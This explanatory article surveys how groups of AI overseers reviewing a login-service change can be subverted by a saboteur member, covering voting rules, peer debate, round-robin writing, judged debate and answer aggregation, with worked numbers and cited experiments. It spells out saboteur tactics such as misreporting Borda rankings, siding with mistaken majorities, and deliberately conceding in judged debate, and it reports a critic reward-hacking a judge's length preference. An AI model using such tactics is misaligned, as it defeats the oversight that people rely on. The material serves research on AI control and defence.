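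The condition can fail even without saboteurs. If only 10% of changes are unsafe, overseers who are right 80% of the time raise more false alarms than real ones, and approving every change would be right 90% of the time. In that case, the theorem no longer supports using the truncated mean. The theorem also weights all errors equally, which doesn't suit the login service.

Guo and Kong's formula for the worst-case regret simplifies to

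$$R = e\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-2\gamma},$$

where *e* is the average error rate of one honest overseer. If *e* is 20%, the regret is 20% without saboteurs, 22.5% when they make up a tenth of the group and 26.7% when they make up a fifth. The number of overseers appears nowhere except in the saboteur share.

An example with four honest overseers and one saboteur shows why. When a change is unsafe, all four honest overseers vote "unsafe" 73.3% of the time, and only one of them does the other 26.7%. When a change is safe, none of the four votes "unsafe" 73.3% of the time, and three of them do the other 26.7%. Each honest overseer is still right 80% of the time. The saboteur always votes against the truth, so the organisation sees either four "unsafe" votes or one. Four votes could mean that all the honest overseers caught a flaw, or that three raised a false alarm and the saboteur joined them. The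 organisation's best guess is wrong 26.7% of the time, while the ideal judge, who can leave out the saboteur's vote, is never wrong.

The earlier calculation, in which larger groups did better at a fixed share of saboteurs, assumed that honest overseers make errors independently. But in a group of fifty overseers, ten of them saboteurs, the honest ones could make the same mistakes in blocks of ten. Each block's votes would then add no more information than a single vote.

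The truncated mean also includes plain averaging and majority voting as special cases. With five votes, dropping none gives the plain average, and dropping two from each end leaves only the middle vote, which always matches the majority. The table shows each rule's average error for five overseers who are right 80% of the time when honest. The saboteur always votes for the wrong answer.

| Rule | All honest, independent errors | One saboteur, independent errors | One saboteur, worst pattern of errors |
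|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five votes | 20.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Average after dropping one vote from each end | 10.9% | 26.6% | 26.7% |
| Majority vote | 5.8% | 18.1% | 40.0% |

The majority does best when errors are independent. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proves that no rule is more accurate than majority voting for an honest group if its members are equally accurate and err independently, and no answer is more likely than another in advance. The majority does worst when, on 40% of changes, exactly two of the four honest overseers are wrong, and none are wrong on the rest, because the saboteur then breaks the tie on that 40%.

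The truncated mean limits this damage by giving an intermediate number when the vote is close. An organisation that rounds this number to a yes or no gets the same verdict as a majority vote, because dropping the same number of votes from each end doesn't change which side has more. To keep the guarantee, Guo and Kong have the organisation follow one of the remaining votes at random. An organisation might prefer to send close cases to another reviewer.

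Majority voting may be good enough in practice. Guo and Kong trained 100 image classifiers, each on a different random sample of the same pictures, to tell whether a picture belonged to a particular class, such as cats. The classifiers were right about 85% of the time on average. They then added saboteurs that always voted against the honest majority. The majority vote and the randomised truncated rule were both right about 96% of the time, compared with about 98% for a single classifier trained on all the pictures. Following one classifier chosen at random did much worse, especially as the number of saboteurs grew. The honest classifiers were accurate enough that the majority vote rarely came close to its worst case.

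The theorem covers only yes-or-no votes, so it does not show that a truncated mean is the best way to combine risk scores. For richer reports, Guo and Kong's results are mostly negative. Suppose one honest overseer knows that a change is unsafe and reports a 100% probability that it is, the other honest overseers have learned nothing and report the 50% they started with, and the saboteur reports 0%. The organisation would see the same reports if the change were safe and the informed overseer and the saboteur had swapped roles. So no rule that ignores who sent which report can guarantee anything better than always answering 50%, however many uninformed overseers there are. With *m* possible answers, *m* − 1 saboteurs are enough to cause the same problem.

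That result requires one overseer to know everything and the rest to know nothing. Guo and Kong also show that the possible damage is smaller when no small group of reports could change the ideal judge's conclusion much. For the login service, this means several overseers should be able to find each kind of flaw. If only one overseer understands login security, a saboteur can cancel out that overseer's report by claiming the opposite with equal confidence.

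### More than two options

When the overseers have to choose among several options, such as approving the login change, patching it first or rejecting it, they can rank the options instead of voting for one. Ranking lets a saboteur lie about its second and third choices as well as its first.

For example, the Borda rule gives two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for third. Two honest overseers who missed the flaw rank the options as approve, patch, reject. A third has doubts and ranks them patch, approve, reject, and the fourth, who found the flaw, ranks them patch, reject, approve. Patching leads approval by six points to five, and rejection has one. If the saboteur submits its real ranking of approve, patch, reject, approval and patching tie at seven, and patching wins because the organisation breaks ties in favour of caution. If the saboteur instead ranks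 patching last, approval wins by seven points to six.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no voting rule fully removes this problem. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the theorem covers every rule that involves no chance, lets at least three options win and doesn't let one voter dictate the result. Under any such rule, there is some set of ballots where a voter gets an outcome it prefers by misreporting its ranking.

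The theorem doesn't apply to a majority vote between two options, where voters never gain by voting against their own preference. This doesn't protect against a saboteur. A saboteur that votes "safe" because it wants the change approved is reporting its preference accurately but lying about the code, which the theorem doesn't address. Even a rule that prevents misreported rankings can produce the outcome the saboteur wants. In the Borda example, approval beats each of the other options by majority vote even if the saboteur submits its real ranking, because the two overseers who missed the flaw agree with it.

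GEDI (2024) was an early test of ranked ballots among language models. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) reports that it compared voting rules in committees of 3 to 11 models. Rules that elect any option able to beat every other one-to-one were more accurate than plurality voting, which counts only first choices, and held up better against corrupted voters. But GEDI did not test strategic ballots or organised blocs, so its results don't show how these rules perform against a saboteur that plans its ballot around the rule.

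Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a benchmark to test whether language models can find dishonest ballots that would get them a better result than an honest one. It covers five voting rules and contains 600 small elections, each with five voters and three to five options. The model is given its preferences and the other four ballots, and a program checks every ballot the model could submit. At least one such dishonest ballot exists in half the elections. In those elections, a ballot chosen at random works 22% of the time, ranging from about 13% under Borda to 30% under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices. The paper reports no results for language models. A saboteur in a secret vote would find the task harder because it wouldn't see the other ballots.

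### What counting answers cannot do

Better ways of counting can't help once the saboteurs and the people they mislead outnumber everybody else. *The Consensus Trap* contains a proof that applies to any rule that looks only at the final answers and treats all participants alike and all answers alike. Such a rule can't satisfy both of these requirements:

- choose the right answer more than half the time whenever fewer than half the participants are corrupted;
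- choose it at least half the time when a bare majority is corrupted.

The proof compares two situations that produce the same ballots. Suppose that three of five participants answer A and two answer B. If A is right and the two who answered B are corrupted, the rule must choose A more than half the time to meet the first requirement. If B is right and the three who answered A are corrupted, the ballots are identical, so the rule still chooses A more than half the time and fails the second requirement.

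The experiments in *The Consensus Trap* show how suddenly voting fails at this point. Among five copies of Llama 3.3 70B, majority voting was right 92.3% of the time with one corrupted copy, 88.0% with two and 15.4% with three, averaged over six sets of reasoning problems. With Qwen3 30B, voting still averaged 80.4% with three corrupted copies, apparently because these copies, like Llama 4 Scout, often failed to follow their instructions.

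One saboteur among five overseers can get a majority if two honest overseers miss the flaw. The organisation then receives three "safe" votes and two "unsafe" ones, the same split it might receive for a harmless change that two overseers had misread. The votes alone don't distinguish the two cases, so the organisation needs more information. It could read the overseers' reasons, or give more weight to overseers with better records.

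It could also require four "safe" votes to approve a change, rather than a majority. Under the same assumptions as before, a saboteur that always votes "safe" would then get 2.7% of unsafe changes approved, compared with 18.1% under majority voting. But a fully honest group would approve 73.7% of safe changes, down from 94.2%, and a saboteur that always votes "unsafe" could cut this to 41%.

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, study a related way to limit what one rogue participant can do when decisions are made in sequence. They require that, for any harmful outcome, at least two participants had the power to prevent it whatever the others did, and they call this two-oversight. A majority vote taken in turn does not meet this requirement. If the first three of five overseers approve a dangerous change, none of them could have guaranteed that it was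 blocked, because the other four could have outvoted any single objection.

Requiring two overseers to sign off in turn provides two-oversight, since either can stop the change. Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever some division of the decisions among participants achieves two-oversight, two participants are enough. The proof concerns the power to prevent harm, but an overseer who misses the flaw has no reason to use that power. If each honest overseer independently catches 80% of unsafe changes, two honest overseers would let 4% through. If one of the two is a saboteur that approves everything, 20% would get through, slightly more than with a majority vote among five overseers, one of them a saboteur.

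## Debate among peers

In a secret vote, an overseer who finds the login flaw has no way to show it to the others. Peer debate lets every overseer, including the saboteur, argue its case. Debate helps a group with a saboteur only if the honest overseers correct more of one another's mistakes than the saboteur adds.

### How a saboteur acts in a debate

Suppose three honest overseers answer "unsafe" in the first round, while the fourth honest overseer and the saboteur answer "safe". In the second round, the honest overseer who missed the flaw reads three descriptions of it, and the three who found it read the saboteur's explanation of why it is harmless. Because all five overseers revise at the same time, a reply to the saboteur's argument reaches the others one round after the argument does.

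The saboteur votes against the right answer with or without discussion, but discussion means it can also change honest votes. Each overseer it persuades moves one vote from the right answer to the wrong one. In this example "unsafe" leads by three votes to two, so the saboteur needs to persuade only one overseer to reverse the result.

### When discussion beats a plain vote

Take the earlier case of four honest overseers who are each right 80% of the time, independently, and a saboteur who always votes for the wrong answer. A plain majority vote is right 81.9% of the time. Now suppose the overseers talk first. The saboteur's arguments make each honest overseer who was right switch sides with probability 0.1, and no overseer who was wrong switches to the right answer. Each honest overseer's accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and the group's accuracy falls to

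$$4(0.72)^3(0.28) + (0.72)^4 \approx 68.7\%.$$

The saboteur's vote lowers the group's score by 12.3 points relative to five honest voters, and its arguments lower it by another 13.2. About 11 of those 13.2 points come from changes that exactly three honest overseers had judged correctly, where the group reaches the wrong verdict if even one of the three switches sides.

Real discussions also correct mistakes. Let *p* be an honest overseer's accuracy before the discussion, *f* the probability that one who was right ends up wrong, and *c* the probability that one who was wrong ends up right. Accuracy after the discussion is

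$$p' = p(1-f) + (1-p)c,$$

which is higher than *p* only if

$$(1-p)\,c > p\,f.$$

The more accurate the overseers are, the larger *c* must be relative to *f* for discussion to help, because they have more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. At 80% accuracy, *c* must be more than four times *f*, and at 60% it must be more than one and a half times *f*. In the example, where *f* is 0.1, discussion neither helps nor hurts if it corrects 40% of wrong answers. If it corrects 60%, the group is right 87.7% of the time despite the saboteur, which is better than the plain vote.

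If the same rates applied in every round, an overseer's accuracy would move toward *c*/(*c* + *f*), whatever its starting value. With no corrections and a 10% chance of flipping in each of four revisions, the group in the example would be right only 35% of the time. But the rates usually fall as a debate goes on, because people and models settle on an answer.

The condition compares overseers' individual accuracy, and it determines whether the majority becomes more accurate only if overseers revise their answers independently. If they don't, debate can make every overseer more accurate without making the group more accurate. Suppose five honest overseers all adopt whichever answer had a majority in the first round. Each overseer's accuracy rises from 80% to 94.2%, but the verdict is the same one a vote would have produced before the debate.

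### Honest groups gain less than expected

Flips and corrections may simply cancel out, even without a saboteur. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved that they do in a simple model of debate. Each participant has a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the participant adds one to an answer's weight for every participant who gave that answer, itself included. Suppose a participant's weights add up to *A*, its probability of giving the right answer is *p*, and it reads *n* answers from participants whose average probability of being right is *p̄*. Its expected probability after the round is

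$$\frac{A\,p + n\,\bar p}{A+n}.$$

If *p̄* equals *p*, the expected next value is the present value, *p*, which makes the process a martingale. The value may rise or fall in any one debate, but on average debate leaves each participant as accurate as before. It also makes the final votes less independent, because everyone has read the same answers, so a vote after the debate can be worse than a vote before it.

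The experiments agree with the model fairly well. Choi and colleagues ran five copies of a small language model on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5 7B, a majority vote without discussion was right 76.9% of the time on average, and the best of nine debate set-ups was right 73.8% of the time. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. Debate did better than voting on some tasks, such as medical questions, where its best score with Qwen was 81.6%, against 79.4% for the vote. A version of debate in which participants kept any answer that had matched the previous majority closed most of the gap with the vote on average.

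Participants in the model count answers and ignore the arguments for them, so the model leaves out the main reason for holding a debate. An overseer who points to the faulty line of code has no more influence than one who only says "unsafe". The martingale result therefore describes a group whose members can't tell a good argument from a bad one.

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, reports a larger gap. Three language models read the same news sources and judged how 1,189 prediction-market questions had turned out. When they answered independently and the system weighted their votes by confidence, it was right 83.4% of the time. When they read one another's reasoning and revised once, it was right 76.1% of the time. Kota attributes the drop to confident models whose reasoning led others to abandon right answers.

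The revisions don't support that explanation. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two. Their accuracy must therefore have been close to 76% before they read anything from one another. The two set-ups gave the models different instructions for their first answers, which may account for most of the gap. The changes Kota observed during discussion are close to the martingale, since they nearly cancelled out.

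Overseers in a debate may be least likely to correct a mistake when most of the group shares it. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had honest teams of models solve logic puzzles about characters who lie or tell the truth. Success depended most on how well the members reasoned and how much they differed from one another, but majority pressure also discouraged members from correcting mistakes independently. A saboteur can exploit this without inventing an error. If two of four honest overseers miss a flaw, the saboteur can side with them, so that three of the five hold the mistaken view.

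### What one hostile debater changes

The martingale result requires that the other participants be right as often as the one reading their answers, and a saboteur breaks that condition. Suppose one of five participants never gives the right answer and never changes its mind, while the other four each start with an 80% chance of being right and weights that add up to 10. The average probability of a right answer across all five is then four-fifths of the honest participants' own. By the formula above, an honest participant's expected accuracy falls from 80% to 74.7% after one revision and to about 66% after four. This happens even though the honest participants give the saboteur's answer no more weight than any other participant's.

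In an early test in 2024, Amayuelas and colleagues ran three-round debates among three participants, using five language models that are all far behind the best models of 2026. Adding a saboteur lowered the group's final accuracy by between 10% and almost 40%. GPT-4o, the strongest of the five, held up best. Adding rounds or participants did not remove the effect. The drop includes the saboteur's own wrong vote, which is one of the three votes in a group that size.

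In June 2026, Nilayam and colleagues separated the two kinds of damage by scoring only the honest participants. Their three-member panels differed only in the third member, which was another copy of the same model, an honest outside model or a hostile one. The main tests used 262 hard mathematics problems, and the researchers ran each panel three times.

The study's main measure is the harmful-revision rate, the share of honest participants' answer changes that end in a wrong answer. It counts changes at the first revision, when the only new information is what the others have just written. Among copies of Llama 3.1 70B, 89% of changes were harmful. The rate fell to 35% with the honest outsider, gpt-oss-120b, but was 90% with its hostile version.

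The share of answer changes that were harmful was similar in the all-Llama panel and with the saboteur (89% and 90%), but the honest models changed their answers much more often with the saboteur, at 44% of opportunities compared with 12%. Harmful changes therefore rose from 11% of all opportunities to about 40%. With the honest outsider, the Llama models changed their answers nearly as often (42%), but most of the changes were corrections.

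A harmful revision also doesn't always lower accuracy, because Nilayam and colleagues count changes from one wrong answer to another as harmful. With the saboteur present, the honest models' accuracy fell from 43.7% to 34.2% in the first revision, and they corrected a wrong answer in 4.4% of opportunities to revise. They must therefore have abandoned roughly 30% of their correct answers and corrected about 8% of their wrong ones. The worked example used a milder flip rate of 0.1. With the honest outsider, the honest models corrected nearly half of their wrong answers and lost very few correct ones.

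### Whether to let an outsider in

An organisation that adds an outside model to a panel may not know whether it is honest. Let *q* be the probability that it is a saboteur. If an honest outsider improves the result by *B* and a hostile one worsens it by *D*, adding the outsider helps on average when (1 − *q*)*B* is greater than *qD*, which means when

$$q < \frac{B}{B+D}.$$

Nilayam and colleagues call this limit the break-even prior and calculate it from harmful-revision rates. The last column of the table shows the same calculation using the honest participants' accuracy at the end of the debate.

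| Honest participants and task | Harmful revision: same-model panel | Honest outsider | Hostile outsider | Break-even prior, harmful revision | Break-even prior, final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 89% | 35% | 90% | 98% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 74% | 59% | 76% | 88% | 96% |
| Llama 1B, school arithmetic | 84% | 75% | 87% | 76% | 34% |

Final accuracy is a better guide than harmful revision to whether an organisation should add an outsider to its panel. Going by harmful revision, an organisation with a Llama 70B panel should add an outsider even if it is 95% sure that the outsider is a saboteur, but a hostile outsider cut that panel's final accuracy by 20 points. The highest acceptable chance of sabotage based on final accuracy is 59% for that panel and 34% for the small models, which lost about 7 points to a hostile outsider and gained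 less than 4 from an honest one. The 96% for GPT-4.1 is very uncertain because it depends on a measured loss of 0.3 points.

Both versions give equal weight to losing a right answer and missing a correction. For the login service, approving a flawed change is much worse than delaying a safe one, so the acceptable probability of a hostile outsider would be lower.

Nilayam and colleagues also tested panels that already contain a saboteur. They made one of three copies of the same model hostile, then replaced one of the two honest copies with an honest outsider. They measured the flip rate, which is the share of questions that at least one honest participant ends up getting wrong, out of those that all honest participants first got right.

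| Honest participants and task | All honest, same model | One copy is a saboteur | Saboteur stays, honest outsider joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science problems | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

With Llama, the saboteur more than doubled the flip rate, while the honest outsider lowered it below the rate for the panel without a saboteur. The saboteur was no more capable than the other panel members, so greater ability can't explain the increase. With GPT-4.1 on mathematics, the same kind of saboteur had almost no effect on flips.

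An outsider could protect the panel because it was trained differently or because it is more capable. Two copies of one model tend to misunderstand the same problems and accept the same bad arguments, so they can't help each other much when a third copy argues for a wrong answer. A model with different training is more likely to notice the error and explain it. But gpt-oss-120b may just be better at hard mathematics than Llama 3.1 70B, in which case a stronger Llama model might have protected the panel equally well. The experiment didn't include that comparison. In the GPT-4.1 panels, the outsider came from the same company as the other models, OpenAI.

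The way the flip rate is counted also favours the mixed panel. Its two honest participants are one Llama model and the outsider, so the 6.1% partly reflects how rarely the outsider changes its own answer. The all-honest panel has three honest participants, so one more participant could abandon a right answer. A cleaner test would follow only the Llama model that stays in the panel.

The saboteur in these experiments also used a fairly simple strategy: it committed to one wrong answer and defended it. When Nilayam and colleagues varied its case from a bare assertion to a full derivation, on 100 problems with GPT-4.1, the flip rate ranged from 5.4% to 10.0% with no clear trend. Honest models can check a mathematical derivation themselves, so making a false one more elaborate may gain little. An argument about whether a login change is safe is often harder to check. Training can also make a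 saboteur much more dangerous. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single trained insider cut a debating group's accuracy from 69% to 25%, and that training the honest participants on examples of such attacks largely removed the effect.

### Planted participants in human groups

Psychologists began planting saboteurs in groups of people in the 1950s. In Solomon Asch's experiments, participants said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length, after several people secretly working with him had given the same wrong answer. The participants went along with the wrong answer on about a third of these trials, although almost nobody made such mistakes alone.

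In Asch's experiments, a single confederate had almost no effect, two produced errors on about 14% of trials, and three on about 32%. When one other person gave the right answer, errors fell to about a quarter of their previous level. A lone saboteur among five overseers is in the weakest position Asch tested, unless honest overseers mistakenly agree with it. The honest outsider had a similar effect on the Llama panel to Asch's lone dissenter, although the outsider also gave reasons.

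In a 1969 study by Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Marianne Naffrechoux, two confederates in each group of six called a series of blue slides green. When they did so every time, the other four members said "green" in about 8% of their answers. When the confederates said "green" for only two-thirds of the slides, the figure was about 1%. The minority thus had more influence when it was consistent, and a saboteur that has already decided on its answer can easily be consistent.

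These experiments measured only the influence of other people's answers, because nobody was allowed to argue. When people can argue, the outcome depends on the type of question. Kota cites research by the psychologist Patrick Laughlin that distinguishes problems with a demonstrable answer from matters of judgment. One person with the right answer can win over the whole group on a demonstrable problem, but on a matter of judgment the majority usually prevails, whether or not it is right. An overseer can demonstrate the login flaw by writing a short test that opens a stranger's account, and a saboteur will struggle to argue against the result. An overseer who only has a feeling that the new code is fragile will find it much harder to persuade the others.

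### Debate compared with voting

*The Consensus Trap* reported that debate scored below voting when one or two of five participants favoured a wrong answer. With one corrupted participant, debate was right 87.8% of the time on average and voting 90.8%. With two, the figures were 78.6% and 86.1%. The paper's scores for each model show that nearly all of the difference comes from one model, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B. With two corrupted participants, a group of Qwen2.5 Coder models was right 83.3% of the time if it voted and 45.3% if it debated. Averaged over the other four models, debate and voting were within half a percentage point of each other, with either one or two corrupted participants.

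*The Consensus Trap* shows that debate can be disastrous with a model that gives in too easily, but it doesn't establish that debate is generally worse than voting when saboteurs are in the minority. An organisation would need to test its own overseers before letting them debate. The experiment has no debate score for an all-honest group, so nobody can calculate how much accuracy debate lost to the corrupted participants.

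### Writing one answer together

In an ordinary debate, participants read one another's reasoning only after each has written a complete answer and committed to a position. *The Consensus Trap* proposes round-robin collaboration, in which participants take turns extending a single answer. Each writes at most 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, before the next continues from there. A participant who notices a mistake can correct it immediately, and everyone who writes afterwards has read the correction. The group produces five such answers separately, then takes a majority vote among them.

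In the login example, the saboteur might write that the new code checks every password before it opens an account. The next overseer could add that one path through the code skips the check. The third would then have to continue an answer that already describes the flaw.

When corrupted participants were in the minority (one or two out of five), the method was on average only 0.1 points more accurate than voting. With three corrupted participants it was 28 points more accurate, and with four it was 22 points more accurate. In the most extreme case, a task that required Llama 3.3 70B to track moving objects, three corrupted participants reduced voting to 0.8% accuracy, while round-robin groups were right 89.1% of the time. The majority barrier described earlier doesn't apply because it covers only rules applied to finished answers.

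Numbers matter less in this method because what counts is how far each turn moves the shared answer. Suppose an honest turn improves the answer by at least *R* on average, and a corrupted turn worsens it by at most *D*. The answer then improves over a full cycle of turns, on average, as long as the corrupted share is below

$$\frac{R}{R+D}.$$

This limit is above one half if honest turns are stronger than corrupted ones. They were stronger in a small test on 32 questions, with three of the five participants corrupted. The researchers paused the writing after each turn and measured, on a logarithmic scale, how strongly the text so far favoured the right answer over the planted one. Within full cycles, an honest turn raised this measure by about 0.35 and a corrupted turn lowered it by about 0.05. Two honest turns therefore easily outweighed three corrupted ones on average, although only 57%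 of the cycles moved toward the right answer.

The weak effect of the corrupted turns is a reason to be cautious about the method. The experimenters told the corrupted participants, with great confidence, that a particular wrong answer was right, but did not order them to choose it. Corrupted participants that received sound reasoning often continued it, whereas a real saboteur would use its turn to undo the correction.

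The results are less favourable when more forceful instructions order the corrupted participants to choose the wrong answer. Averaged over five models and six tasks, round-robin groups scored about 2 points below voting when one of the five participants was corrupted and about 11 points below when two were, but about 29 points above when three were. Every turn gives a determined saboteur a chance to damage an answer that the honest participants are relying on, whereas in a vote it can spoil only its own answer.

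Speaking last didn't give corrupted participants a measurable advantage. With Llama 4 Scout and three corrupted participants, for example, the shared answer was right 71.7% of the time when an honest participant wrote the last part and 70.8% when a corrupted one did.

Round-robin writing therefore protects against a corrupted majority, and in one test it took only about 10% more time than voting. On this evidence, it would not help an organisation that fears a single saboteur among five overseers, and it might slightly reduce accuracy if the saboteur is determined.

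## When one judge or writer makes the final decision

Under a majority vote, a saboteur that has persuaded nobody cannot overturn four correct votes. An organisation can instead let one participant read what the others have written and decide alone, either as a judge who picks a side or as a writer who merges several answers into one. The saboteur's influence is then no longer limited to one vote in five, but depends on how much weight the decider gives its text.

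The honest overseers' influence has no fixed limit either. Suppose again that four honest overseers each have an independent 80% chance of finding the login flaw, while the saboteur calls the change safe. A majority vote among the five catches the flaw 81.9% of the time. A separate decider who always believed the saboteur would never catch it, but one who always recognised a sound description of the flaw would catch it whenever at least one honest overseer had found it, which is 99.8% of the time.

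### An opponent with a reason to expose the lie

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed judged debate as a method of scalable oversight. Two AI systems compete in a zero-sum game, taking turns making short statements to a human judge. The debaters may choose their own answers, but experimenters usually assign one of them the wrong side. The method therefore relies on an opponent who wins by exposing the lie, rather than on trust in the debaters.

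The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because an opponent needs to find only one flaw in a liar's case. Suppose a debater defends the login change with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of them false. The opponent says which half contains the false step, then does the same for that half, and after about ten rounds the judge has only one step to check. Irving and colleagues proved that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge capable only of quick (polynomial-time) checks can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

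"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment in which the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. Given six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. In those games the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the game, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time. Neither debater could lie about the pixels, whereas a debater arguing about code can misdescribe what a line does.

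### Flaws that neither side can find

Halving an argument works only if the opponent knows which half contains the false step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can break an easy question into steps so difficult that neither side can locate the flaw, even if both know that one exists. The problem arose without prompting in debate experiments in 2020.

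If one step in a 200-step argument is false and the judge has time to check ten at random, it has a 5% chance of finding the false step. Otherwise it will see ten sound steps, just as it would in an honest argument. The opponent can insist that there is a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct argument.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) offers one answer. In its protocols, an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. To defend the login change, a debater would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

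Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, avoids this problem by changing who has to find the flaw. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a subclaim and argue that its probability is too low or too high, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can locate the flaw, the prover can't show that any of the probabilities is wrong, and the estimator wins. A code reviewer in the estimator's position could doubt the login change without naming a bug, and whoever defends the change would have to answer with reliable tests.

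The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose a claim is true only if 20 independent subclaims are all true. If the estimator gives each subclaim a probability of 99%, the claim has an 82% chance of being true, but at 95% each the chance is only 36%. The prover may be unable to show that 95% is too low for any particular subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest prover only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. Even without stability, an honest estimator can beat a false argument on average, using about as much computation as its opponent. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

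For the login service, a protocol that rejects what it can't verify makes the less dangerous kind of mistake. But these guarantees cover only the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win with accurate arguments and still select them to convey something the judge never asked about.

### Tests with human and model judges

The best-known evidence for judged debate comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read, with help from models that could read and quote them. A tool marked which quotations were genuine. The paper compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

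| Judge | No help | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive lone advisers made them less accurate. The opponent therefore makes persuasion safe, and a saboteur could exploit this by taking the opponent's role. If its job were to argue against the login change, it could get the verdict it wanted by conceding early or arguing badly. The judge would then hear only one strong case, as in consultancy, and it would always be for the wrong side.

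Judges in that experiment also needed the debaters to tell them what was in the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, another 2024 study, by Zachary Kenton and others, included mathematics, coding and logic problems. Debate's gains over a lone adviser were smaller in that study, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). Some of debate's advantage in the story experiment probably came from giving judges access to evidence they couldn't otherwise see.

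Elasky and colleagues ran their own tests on programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Judges in those pairings also endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Endorsing a wrong answer is the kind of error that would let the flawed login change ship. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference to the score. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. Later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The critic in these tests was free to give its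 own assessment, so the results don't show how a judge copes with a hostile one.

People seem to gain more from debate than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a lone adviser left it at about 50%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

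Human judges also respond to how debaters present a case. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a style of argument designed to exploit a known bias in human judgment. This moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a margin of error of nearly 6 points. The favoured side was sometimes accusing the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect, so the technique did not systematically push judges toward the truth. The researchers had kept only versions that changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges. An unselected attempt might have a smaller effect, but a saboteur could select arguments in the same way.

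A saboteur may be less persuasive when it argues for something it doesn't believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that, on questions with no known right answer, models argue more persuasively for positions they already believe. Training could remove this disadvantage by teaching a debater what a particular judge will accept.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained one model to play both a problem-solver and a critic on mathematics problems. A weaker model judged whether each solution was right, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Without a length limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for longer text. With limits of up to 150 words, the solver reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it trained without a critic,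 and it kept that accuracy for much longer.

Kenton and colleagues also instructed the players to mislead the judge. The solver at first gave wrong answers, but training rewarded it for convincing the judge, and it went back to solving the problems correctly. But when the researchers weakened the judge, the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them, although the solver still learned about as well as before. Kenton and colleagues call these instructions a relatively mild test. A saboteur with its own aim might not give that aim up for a reward.

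### One model merges the answers

A writer who merges several answers has more freedom than a judge choosing between two sides. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) put saboteurs in a mixture of agents, a system that passes text through layers of language models. In their version, three models answer a question separately, and three more read those answers and write new ones. A final model, the aggregator, then reads the second set and writes the response, without any vote.

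An automated judge compared the system's responses to 805 open-ended requests with those of a reference model. After a correction for length, the honest system won 49.2% of the comparisons, while the aggregator's model working alone won 38.1%. With one saboteur in the second layer, the system won 37.9%, so a single saboteur cancelled the whole benefit of consulting other models. That saboteur ran on the largest model tested and lowered the win rate by 11.3 points. A saboteur running on a much smaller model in the same position lowered it by 7.0 points.

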